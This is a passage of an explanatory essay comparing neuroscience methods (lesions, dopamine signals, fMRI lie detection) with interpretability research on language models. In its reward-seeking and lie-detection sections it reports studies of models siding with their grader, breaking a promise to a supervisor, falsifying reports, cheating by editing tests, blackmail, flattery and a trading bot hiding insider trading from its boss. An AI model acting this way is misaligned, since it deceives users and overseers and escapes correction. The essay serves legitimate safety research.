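The BLUM team suggested a more direct test, which starts with a patient's errors and looks for the damage to the model that reproduces them. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a search, using the same model and naming test. Fridriksson and several other members of the BLUM team took part. For each of 278 patients, the researchers searched 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion and noise, each with 50 random choices of units. They counted a category as matched if the model's number of responses in it was close enough to the patient's, given how much a person's scores normally vary between two sittings of the test.

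At least one damaged model matched six or more of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%. These figures count the best of 200,000 attempts per patient. If a single random attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a patient, 200,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include a match.

A better measure keeps the layer, proportion and noise the same and varies only which units are damaged. The typical result then matched six categories for only 55.8% of patients, so for many patients a match depended on which units happened to be chosen. Restricting the damage to units that a localizer had identified as most engaged in naming made almost no difference to the matching rate, which further suggests that a match is weak evidence of where a function is located.

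Yang and colleagues included a control for the source of the errors, though with a much smaller search. Five randomly chosen damaged models included a match on six categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for five synthetic profiles generated from the models' overall statistics. When a match required only five categories, the synthetic profiles did just as well (63.4% against 62.7%). The damaged models therefore seem to have a small advantage, but it is hard to interpret because the paper describes the synthetic profiles in one place as lacking the correlations between error types and in another as preserving them. The paper also does not report how many patients 200,000 synthetic profiles would match.

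The most informative result is that damaging the model rarely produced an error common in patients, who often replace a word with a real word that sounds similar, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". Among patients who mainly made this kind of error, it accounted for about 38% of responses on average. In the model it reached only 8.4%, even when the most susceptible layer was damaged. Four of the six patients whom the search failed to match mainly made this kind of error.

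Yang and colleagues attribute the shortage of sound-based errors to how the model stores words. People assemble a spoken word from sounds, so damage can lead them to say a similar-sounding word instead. A language model picks pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that is not arranged by sound, and when noise disrupts the choice, it tends to produce a non-word. The BLUM study had also found too few sound-based errors. Researchers can learn something about the mechanism from the comparison with patients here, because the designs of the two systems can explain why they fail differently.

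### Longer answers show larger differences

A naming test allows few kinds of error. In BLUM's other test, which had only ten items, the prompt asked for a single word and the researchers scored only the first word of the answer, so they would have missed the damage in a model that correctly answered "sheep" and then kept repeating it.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five small language models of about a billion parameters each by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. They collected 112,426 outputs of up to 80 tokens each from these models. They also took 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, with 1,000 from each of five kinds of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked every text for the same list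 of symptoms.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The overall number of symptoms in models and people can't be compared fairly, because the models' figures depend on how much damage the researchers chose to do and include some undamaged models. These factors don't explain the different mix of symptoms, though. Milder damage would make every symptom rarer, but repetition loops were four times as common in the models as in people, while trouble finding words was about seventy times rarer. The loops are partly due to the models always choosing the most probable next token, which encourages repetition.

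Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. Roll and colleagues made this comparison using 561 texts scored by speech-language pathologists, so it does not depend on Gemini. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in the model texts. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted the template for a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did.

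This result qualifies an earlier, more positive one. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to induce Broca's aphasia, in which people speak with effort and little grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but make little sense. They trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with each syndrome and identified the units that contributed most to the learning. They then scrambled up to 2% of the units in the original models, starting with the ones that had contributed most. This lowered the models' scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test more than scrambling the same number of random units did.

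That is a better control than BLUM's, because it varies the damage to the model. It shows that the chosen units matter more for language than random ones do, but not that they matter for a particular syndrome, since the score measures overall severity. Units chosen by training on healthy speakers' transcripts might have done just as much harm. The evidence for distinct syndromes is mainly a few sample answers. Asked "How are you today?", one model with "Broca" damage answered only "Yes", and another with "Wernicke" damage answered "You are not an AI model." Wang and colleagues also used a classifier to check for the two styles of speech, but they applied it to the models trained on patients' transcripts, not to the damaged ones.

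Roll and colleagues also found that some damage to the models produced symptoms closer to one type of aphasia than to another. They concluded that these similarities were much smaller than the differences between the models and people, and that the classical syndromes depend on how the human brain learns and processes language. If so, damage to a language system would not always produce those syndromes.

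### What patient data can validate

Clinical research gives these studies a well-tested way to measure naming errors. The error categories separate problems with meaning from problems with sound, and trained raters can apply them consistently. Repeat testing shows how much a score varies by chance. Patient data can also be evidence against a model as a theory of human naming, as with the sound-based errors missing from the model's output.

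Using stroke lesions to validate an explanation of a language model is much harder. Fridriksson and colleagues give an example of how this might work. If another method suggests that a model's middle layers handle meaning, damaging those layers should produce semantic errors, and the predicted lesions should fall in brain regions that process meaning. Checking for semantic errors is a good test, but checking the predicted lesions adds nothing, because they are calculated from the errors and can't contain any information about the model that the errors lack.

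The two studies of LLaVA show that the brain data do little to constrain such explanations. The BLUM team reported that the earliest layers withstood damage relatively well, and suggested that engineers might be able to remove layers like these. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in the same model. Its average accuracy was 20.2% with damage to the first layer and 71.9% with damage to the last. They used only strong noise, while the BLUM team also used weak noise, which may explain some of the disagreement. But both studies reported a good match with patients, so the match could not show which account of the layers was right.

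Lesions can be useful for studying models without reference to the brain. Roll and colleagues found that damaging the attention components caused somewhat different symptoms from damaging the feed-forward components, which process each word's representation separately. The difference was small but appeared in all three families of small models they tested. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once.

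### Why there is no such record for goals or honesty

When a patient calls a sheep a "goat", an examiner can mark the error without knowing what the patient was thinking, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Some people with brain damage confabulate, which means they give false accounts of recent events and sincerely believe them. A test that scored only whether their statements were true would not distinguish them from liars.

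Damaging a model leads to the same difficulty. Suppose a model makes more false statements after a researcher scrambles one of its layers. It may have lost the relevant facts, the ability to follow an instruction to be accurate, or something that had kept it honest. Aphasia researchers can tell comparable possibilities apart because they have spent decades linking kinds of naming error to stages such as finding a meaning and assembling sounds. Honesty has no agreed set of stages, and no database like the one in South Carolina pairs mapped lesions with scores on a validated test of honesty for hundreds of people.

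The lesion approach is even less suited to studying goals. A lesion shows what a system can no longer do, but a system with a harmful goal may have all its abilities intact and use them to pursue that goal. Clinicians can also compare a stroke patient with healthy speakers, whereas researchers studying a language model's goals would need a comparison model that they already knew had the right goals.

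## Reward signals in brains and models, and claims about goals

Reward signals seem a more promising guide to goals than lesions. Animals repeat actions that bring rewards, and developers train language models similarly, by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. A researcher who found the part of a model that tracks reward might hope to infer the model's goals from it.

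In 2026 a team reported finding such a part and named some of its units after the brain's dopamine neurons. The activity of these units helps predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. Neuroscientists have argued for years over a similar finding in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and their dispute shows how easily researchers can misread such signals. Even a sound reward signal doesn't show which outcome a system is pursuing. The best evidence about that comes from an experiment that measures only models' behavior.

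### Reward prediction error

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward a learner can expect from that point on. A reward prediction error is the gap between what the learner expected and what happened. The temporal-difference version compares estimates from one moment to the next:

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

Here r is any reward just received, V is the estimated value before and after the step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a student has a 0.4 chance of solving an exam problem, then spots a trick that raises it to 0.7. With no reward yet and no discounting (γ = 1), the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the finished answer earns a reward of 1, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and if it earns nothing, the error is −0.7. A learner can use these errors to improve its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first error would raise the estimate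 from 0.4 to 0.43.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the new predicted value minus the previous one. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. The formula gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1, the light raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If it doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

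According to The Transmitter's *Learning theory validated 20 years later*, Clay Holroyd proposed in 2002 that these dopamine changes cause responses in people that scalp electrodes can detect, with larger responses to more surprising results. An early test didn't fit the theory, but a later replication supported it, so Holroyd now thinks the early test had too little statistical power.

The prediction-error formula represents reward only as a number, so an error of 0.3 could come from juice, money or a passed test. A recording of dopamine neurons can therefore show that an outcome was better than expected without showing what the animal wanted. In monkey experiments, researchers know the animal wants juice because they keep it thirsty and supply the juice.

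### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for both quantities in models solving problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. They call each coordinate of the activity that passes from layer to layer a neuron. The value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. For each layer, they trained a small network as a probe to estimate this value from the model's activity. They then ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from its input. The probe did about as well with the top 1% of neurons as with all of them, and they named these value neurons. They found value neurons in Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, and on science questions, coding and instruction-following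 as well as mathematics.

To find dopamine neurons, they split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete it several times from each paragraph break. If 4 of 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 7 of 10 after it, the paragraph's error is 0.3, as in the student's case. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. The probe was modestly accurate. In one model, the rank correlation between its predictions and the estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers, and fell to 0.15 when they included errors as small as 0.1.

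The second probe was still useful. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each next step on 500 competition problems, and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative, in which the model rated its own candidates.

The value neurons did less well at predicting, before the model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. Xu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a question the model will get right scores higher than one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The value neurons averaged 0.67, and question length alone averaged 0.62. In the smallest model, question length did better on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also scored the value neurons at whichever degree of pruning worked best, an advantage that question length did not have. They report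 no comparison with a network with random weights.

In an ablation experiment, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and then measured its accuracy on the competition problems. Its accuracy before the ablation was 75.2%.

| Coordinates set to zero (1%) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
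| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Ranked most important by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

In layer 2, removing value neurons also lowered accuracy on easier mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall barely changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may therefore be specific to reward.

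Xu and colleagues also compared the damage from removing value neurons in layer 2 with the damage from removing coordinates known for extreme activity, which addresses the objection that Hanna and colleagues raised against the language localizer. The most damaging of these controls lowered the model's score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This is a good control, although Xu and colleagues still list overlap with very active coordinates as a possible confound.

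The case for specificity is weaker, because answer length could also explain the difference. A mathematical solution takes hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer may need only a few. If the damage adds a 0.2% chance at each token of an error that ruins the answer, a five-token answer avoids such an error 99% of the time, but a 400-token solution does so only 45% of the time. Copying a long passage would be a better comparison, because it takes many tokens but little reasoning.

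A deeper problem is that the selection procedure evidently doesn't always find the coordinates that the model uses for the thing being probed. In the next-token control, removing the coordinates that the probe relied on most did no harm, even though a language model predicts the next token at every step. The value neurons clearly matter for solving problems, but their importance may have nothing to do with value. Xu and colleagues claim causal evidence in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call the interventions preliminary, which is the better description.

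### Action-value neurons in unrelated recordings

Neuroscientists have also looked for neurons that represent the value of an action. In a typical experiment, a rat or monkey repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the chance of reward for each changes every few dozen trials. Researchers use the animal's past choices and rewards to estimate the value of each action, then check whether a neuron's firing rate correlates with exactly one of the two values. By this test, 10–40% of neurons in the striatum appeared to represent action values.

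Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the test for action-value neurons to neurons that could not have represented action values. They simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and paired them with action values from a separate simulation. The test classified 42% as action-value neurons, the same share it detected among simulated neurons that did encode action values. They also applied the test to real recordings paired with the same unrelated values.

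| Recording | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated random drift | 42% |
| Motor cortex of an awake monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats in a different learning task | 43% |

Chance should produce a little under 10%. The excess arises because the test treats trials as independent, although both signals change slowly. If both stay roughly level for 40 trials at a time, a session of 174 trials offers only about four independent comparisons, and two unrelated signals will often agree on all four. Adding trials does not help, because the test then allows for less chance variation between trials while the drift remains.

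A second confound would exist even without drift. An animal's policy, its probability of choosing one action, depends on the difference between the two action values, so a neuron that encodes the policy correlates with both. If each correlation reached significance half the time and the two tests were independent, exactly one test would be significant in half of these neurons, and a researcher would label that half as representing a single action value. In a simulation where the learner never computed action values, 38% of policy neurons were classified as action-value neurons.

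Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed testing whether a neuron's activity follows the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. In one set of earlier recordings, the test reduced the share of neurons classified as encoding action values from 32% to 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance. However, it recognised only 29% of the simulated neurons that did encode action values.

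Shin, Jang and colleagues, whose earlier work was among the targets, replied three years later in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021). They reanalysed their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain with four corrected tests, two of which scrambled the timing of each neuron's activity while preserving how strongly it drifted. All four gave about 5% false positives on simulated neurons with no signal. On the real recordings, three of the tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except one part of the striatum. The fourth, a comparison with other sessions, found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues think this test is too strict for their data because the better option switched sides in every block, which made the values in different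 sessions similar.

This reply largely answers the objection about drift for these recordings. It is a weaker answer to the second confound, because most of the action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, their difference, or both. Shin and colleagues conclude that single neurons mix several of these quantities. None of the tests shows which of these quantities, if any, the animal's brain reads from those neurons when it chooses.

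### Does the model study make the same mistake?

Drift cannot explain the predictions that value neurons make before an answer begins, because each question gives only one measurement and the questions come in no meaningful order.

The dopamine probe is more exposed to false correlations from drift, because the paragraphs of an answer follow one another. But an unrelated coordinate that drifted would correlate positively with the errors in some answers and negatively in others, so it would not help the probe on new answers. Xu and colleagues tested the probe on held-out material, which protects against this problem if they held out whole answers and not just some paragraphs from each. The striatal studies lacked this protection.

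A trend shared by many answers could still make the probe's results misleading. Suppose paragraphs that state a result and large positive errors both tend to come late in an answer. A coordinate that responds to the wording of a conclusion would then predict the errors without representing expectations. Xu and colleagues could check this by pairing each answer's activity with the errors from another answer of similar length, much as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired neurons with other sessions, but they do not report doing so.

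Some of their evidence also comes from plots of one coordinate, number 1,517 in layer 5, which peaks when the model makes a key step and dips when it makes an error. A few matching plots are weak evidence because there were thousands of coordinates to choose from, and two of the randomly drifting neurons from 2018 looked just as convincing. The same coordinate ranked among the top 50 on a second set of problems, which is stronger evidence.

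The second confound applies fully here, because a coordinate that predicts success may encode question length, the topic, or how familiar the wording is. Calling it a value neuron because value neurons in the brain also predict reward would be a reverse inference. Xu and colleagues state that the names describe an analogy in computational role and do not establish a biological correspondence.

### One success signal, several goals

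Even if all these objections failed, the result would show only that a signal predicts success. A chess commentator can predict the winner without caring who wins. If the signal drives choice, altering it should change which option the system takes. To have a goal, the system would also have to keep pursuing the same outcome in new situations and by new means.

The experiments show that value neurons carry predictions, but not that the model uses them to choose its next step. In the guided search, the researchers' probe made that choice. Ablating the neurons made the model worse at mathematics, but that shows only a loss of ability. If the model used the neurons to choose, turning them up during a poor line of reasoning should make it persist, and turning them down during a good one should make it start again. Xu and colleagues leave this test to future work.

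Predictions also cannot identify a goal, because different goals can produce the same predictions. Value depends only on the rewards a learner expects. If two possible goals assign the same reward in every situation that arises during training, they give the same value V at every step, and so the same prediction error δ. An example is a model that writes code for a company whose tests usually work.

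| The signal estimates the chance of | Code works, tests pass | Code is faulty, tests pass | Code works, faulty tests fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | High | Low | High |
| Passing the tests | High | High | Low |
| A satisfied user | High | High until the user notices | Depends on whether the user trusts the tests |

If nearly all of the training looked like the first column, a researcher who recorded the signal there could not tell the three apart. The signal might also be an estimate that the model never acts on. In the study of value neurons, the researchers chose correct answers as the probe's target, so the probe could not have revealed that the model was pursuing something else.

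*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) gives a real example of a success signal that isn't tied to a particular goal. Han and colleagues trained several language models on mazes made of emoji, rewarding them for reaching one emoji and punishing them for reaching another. They picked emoji with no obvious good or bad associations, such as a ruler and a card index, and got the same effects when they swapped the two. They then extracted one direction for rewarded moves and one for punished moves from the trained models' activity. Han writes in *How's it going*, a summary of the paper, that these directions also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Adding the directions to a model's activity changed its expressed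 mood, its confidence and how often it backtracked or refused, including in copies that had not been trained on the maze.

The reward training apparently used a general signal that the models already had for whether things were going well or badly. The same signal worked for both mazes and mathematics, so reading it would not show which one a model was trying to solve. Han's impression is that the trained models do not "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team did not study this rigorously. Value neurons also seem to predate reward training. Of the neurons in the top 1% in a Qwen model before training, about 44% were still in the top 1% afterwards, compared with 1% expected by chance.

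### Steering what a deployed model prefers

Researchers at Anthropic have altered a model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave one direction per emotion.

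They then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted its choices to Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those whose descriptions activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

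Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had picked half the time would then be picked about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 emotions tested, the shift in score closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). These directions therefore influence choice, at least between options described in text. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the directions also affect how often the model cheats on tasks, attempts blackmail and flatters users.

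The experiment provides little evidence about standing goals. The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and do not by themselves keep track of any character's state, including that of the assistant the model plays. Steering may also work by making an activity sound more pleasant, without changing what the model is trying to achieve.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that comes closer to showing a goal, from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Fable 5. The model had an internal representation of its grader, the automated process that scores answers during training. Steering against that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned. This suggests that the model was using information about the grader to earn reward, although the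 reward would also have fallen if steering had merely disrupted the model's work.

### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether models try to satisfy their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In ordinary training, a model whose goal is to help users behaves like one whose goal is a high score, because the grader usually rewards what users want. The researchers therefore needed models that believed the grader rewarded something other than what users wanted.

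Stating a claim in the prompt works badly, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the claim were true. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

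Teaching a model about the grader alone also proved misleading. Told that one authority preferred a certain coding style, models often inferred that the others must want it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature f and a rival authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce f, on a log-odds scale:

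Δ = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when the rival prefers f)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests of neutral features, such as single or double quotation marks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Their choices changed much less when other authorities conflicted, such as users and leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

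In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on which party it believed wanted honesty, and it did what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, involving falsified reports, gave a similar result.

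Højmark and colleagues also checked the method against known answers by training three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On three other tests, it wrongly suggested that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat by editing their tests. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

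This is much better evidence about goals than a reward signal, because it creates situations in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. But it can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being retrained and so protect some other aim, since both would give the same Δ. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, and the trend comes from a single training run. A result near zero could simply mean that the documents failed to instil the belief. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, not as a fixed trait.

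The method resembles a test psychologists have long used on rats, although none of the method came from brain recording. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, they make that food unpleasant by pairing it with sickness, then return the rat to the lever without giving it food. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less, while a rat pressing out of habit keeps pressing.

### What a goal claim requires

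Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding the right concepts in a model is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A researcher has to identify the proposition, which is the complete claim that the concepts form, and then the attitude, because a system can believe that a war has begun, suppose it for the sake of argument, or aim to start one. Most interpretability methods find concepts, and Chalmers notes that the work on attitudes has concentrated on belief and knowledge. Lie detection also requires attributing beliefs.

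Chalmers thinks a system can have goals without having a mind in the full sense. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in a minimal sense, so researchers can study the goals of AI systems without first settling whether they are conscious. Some attitudes, such as goals and beliefs, are active at a given moment, while others are only dispositions, as when someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, active attitudes would lie in the activity and dispositions in the weights. A probe of the network's activity could therefore miss a goal that the current prompt does not activate.

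Behavioural evidence can also mislead. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers reported impressive anecdotes, such as apparently inventive combinations of signs, and were quick to read human intentions into them. Later analysis of film showed that much of the signing by one chimpanzee, Nim, followed his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in studies of scheming, along with a lack of control conditions and little theory about what scheming would consist of. By that standard, the quotations from models' reasoning in Højmark and colleagues' paper are illustrations, as they acknowledge by labelling them cherry-picked, and their case rests on the rates in opposite conditions.

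Evidence that a system persists across situations is therefore not enough to support a claim about its goal. The claim should name the outcome precisely enough to exclude the closest alternatives, such as "a high score from the grader" instead of "success". The evidence should come from situations, or from beliefs instilled in the system, under which those alternative goals would lead to different actions. The pattern of behavior should also be stronger than in a comparison model trained without the suspected incentive.

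Internal evidence could then strengthen the claim. Researchers could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which coding style the grader prefers, and record each copy's success signal. Suppose the signal rose in each copy when it wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, even though users preferred the other style. The signal would then be tracking expected approval rather than code quality. If turning the signal down removed the model's preference for that style without reducing its programming ability, the signal would also be driving the choice. This experiment would not require a comparison with a brain, and no one appears to have run it.

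## Lie detection in brain scanners and in language models

A model that lied to its developers could defeat most tests of its goals, so safety researchers want to detect lying from a model's internal activity. Like neuroscientists working with brain scans, they train decoders to distinguish lies from honest answers. Neuroscientists began about twenty years earlier, and their decoders often did well in the laboratory by picking up something that merely accompanied the lies. Many decoders for language models have the same fault.

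### Lies told to order

In a typical experiment, experimenters tell volunteers when to lie. A volunteer might secretly choose a number between three and eight and then deny it when it appears on a screen, or "steal" a ring or a watch and deny having taken either. Functional MRI records brain activity during both lies and truthful answers. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex tend to be more active during lies, though no region shows this in every study.

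*United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, reviews the accuracy of these experiments. Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold lie detection by fMRI, testified that their accuracy ranged from 86% to 97%. He conceded that it had fallen to 71% in a study with a mock act of sabotage.

Even the high figures are hard to interpret. Someone who has chosen the number five has a reason to notice a five, whether or not they lie about it. When experimenters showed three people the numbers without asking for any answer, the chosen number produced more prefrontal and parietal activity than the others. In another dataset, decoders separated single lies from single truths 78% and 88% of the time, but the volunteers had pressed one button for truths and another for lies, and had pressed the truth button much less often, so the decoders may have detected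 the rarer movement.

Lying also tends to take more effort, because the liar has to keep two versions of events in mind. A decoder that detected only effort would do well in these experiments, but it might clear a well-rehearsed liar and flag someone telling a painful truth. Concluding from effort-related brain activity that someone lied would be a reverse inference. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* notes that it is not yet clear whether extensive rehearsal makes a false story harder to detect. Accuracy also falls when people try to distort the reading.

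Volunteers who lie on instruction also differ from real liars because they never have to choose between telling the truth and benefiting from a lie, as *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out. They have little to lose if nobody believes them.

### The Semrau case

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had reported. He said he had acted in good faith, and Laken scanned him twice in December 2009 to support this. The first scan, about those bills, indicated that he was not being deceptive. The second, about bills for a different service, indicated that he was. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue and repeated the test in January, when it indicated that Semrau was not being deceptive.

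The trial court excluded the evidence, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2012. Nobody knew the method's error rates outside the laboratory. The judges also doubted whether anyone could measure them, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. He was 63, while the volunteers in Laken's studies had been between 18 and 50. No research presented to the court had tested the method on someone who faced prison and was lying about conduct from years earlier.

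The judges also objected to the third scan. Laken had explained the unfavourable result by citing a study in which the method recognised truth-tellers only 6% of the time. If the method flags 94 out of 100 truth-tellers and all of 100 liars, a "deceptive" result raises the probability of a lie from 0.5 to only 100/194, or about 0.52. A "not deceptive" result would be conclusive only if liars never passed. If a liar had a 10% chance of passing any one scan, and the scans were independent, the chance of passing at least one of three would be about 27%.

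The judges also gave separate reasons to exclude the test under a rule against evidence that might mislead a jury. The prosecution had not known about the test beforehand, so Semrau risked nothing by taking it. The result also applied to his answers as a whole, and Laken could not say how many of them might have been lies. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts and acquitted him on nearly all the others, which the judges thought was consistent with a finding that he was truthful overall. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) considered the decision right, given what was then known about the method.

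### Lies that volunteers chose to tell

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, let people decide for themselves whether to lie. They scanned 33 people playing a game with two ways to divide some money between the player and a partner, such as $10 for the player and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner chose between the options without seeing them, relying on a message from the player, who could tell the truth or lie about which option would earn the partner more.

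A control game had the same payoffs, but the messages only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". A player could therefore be selfish without saying anything false.

The researchers averaged each person's brain activity during lies and, separately, during truthful messages. A decoder trained on the other participants identified which average was which for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). In the control game, where nobody lied, the same decoder distinguished selfish from generous choices 69.7% of the time. With only 33 people, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Much of what the decoder detected was evidently selfishness, or something that accompanies it.

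Lee and colleagues then removed the shared signal. If *b* is the list of weights that the decoder gives to the voxels, and *C* lists how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the control game, the corrected weights are

b′ = b − [(b · C) ÷ (C · C)] C,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose there are two voxels, with b = (2, 1) and C = (1, 1). Then b · C is 3 and C · C is 2, so b′ = (0.5, −0.5). A selfish choice that raises activity in both voxels by 1 used to add 3 to the decoder's score and now adds nothing. A lie that raises only the first voxel by 1 used to add 2 and now adds 0.5.

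The corrected decoder distinguished lies from truths in single messages with an AUC of 0.56, almost the same as before. It could also distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, which the original decoder could not, but with an AUC of only 0.53. Part of the visual cortex lost all its predictive power after the correction, while the superior frontal gyrus kept some. The brain activity therefore seems to contain a signal for deception beyond selfishness, but the signal is far too weak for judging a single statement. The correction removes only the confounds that the control game shares with the deception game.

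### Training a probe on a model's lies

To train a deception probe, researchers collect honest and dishonest answers from a language model, often by instructing it to tell the truth or to lie. They record the activity *x* in one layer, for example at the last token of each answer, and fit weights *w* and an offset *c* in

P(lie) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + c))

so that the result is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers.

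Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published some of the best-known probes of this kind in 2025. In one of their tests, a model playing a trading bot can trade on an insider tip and then hide this from its boss. Liars' Bench, a later benchmark paper, found that these probes can fail to generalise to other kinds of lie.

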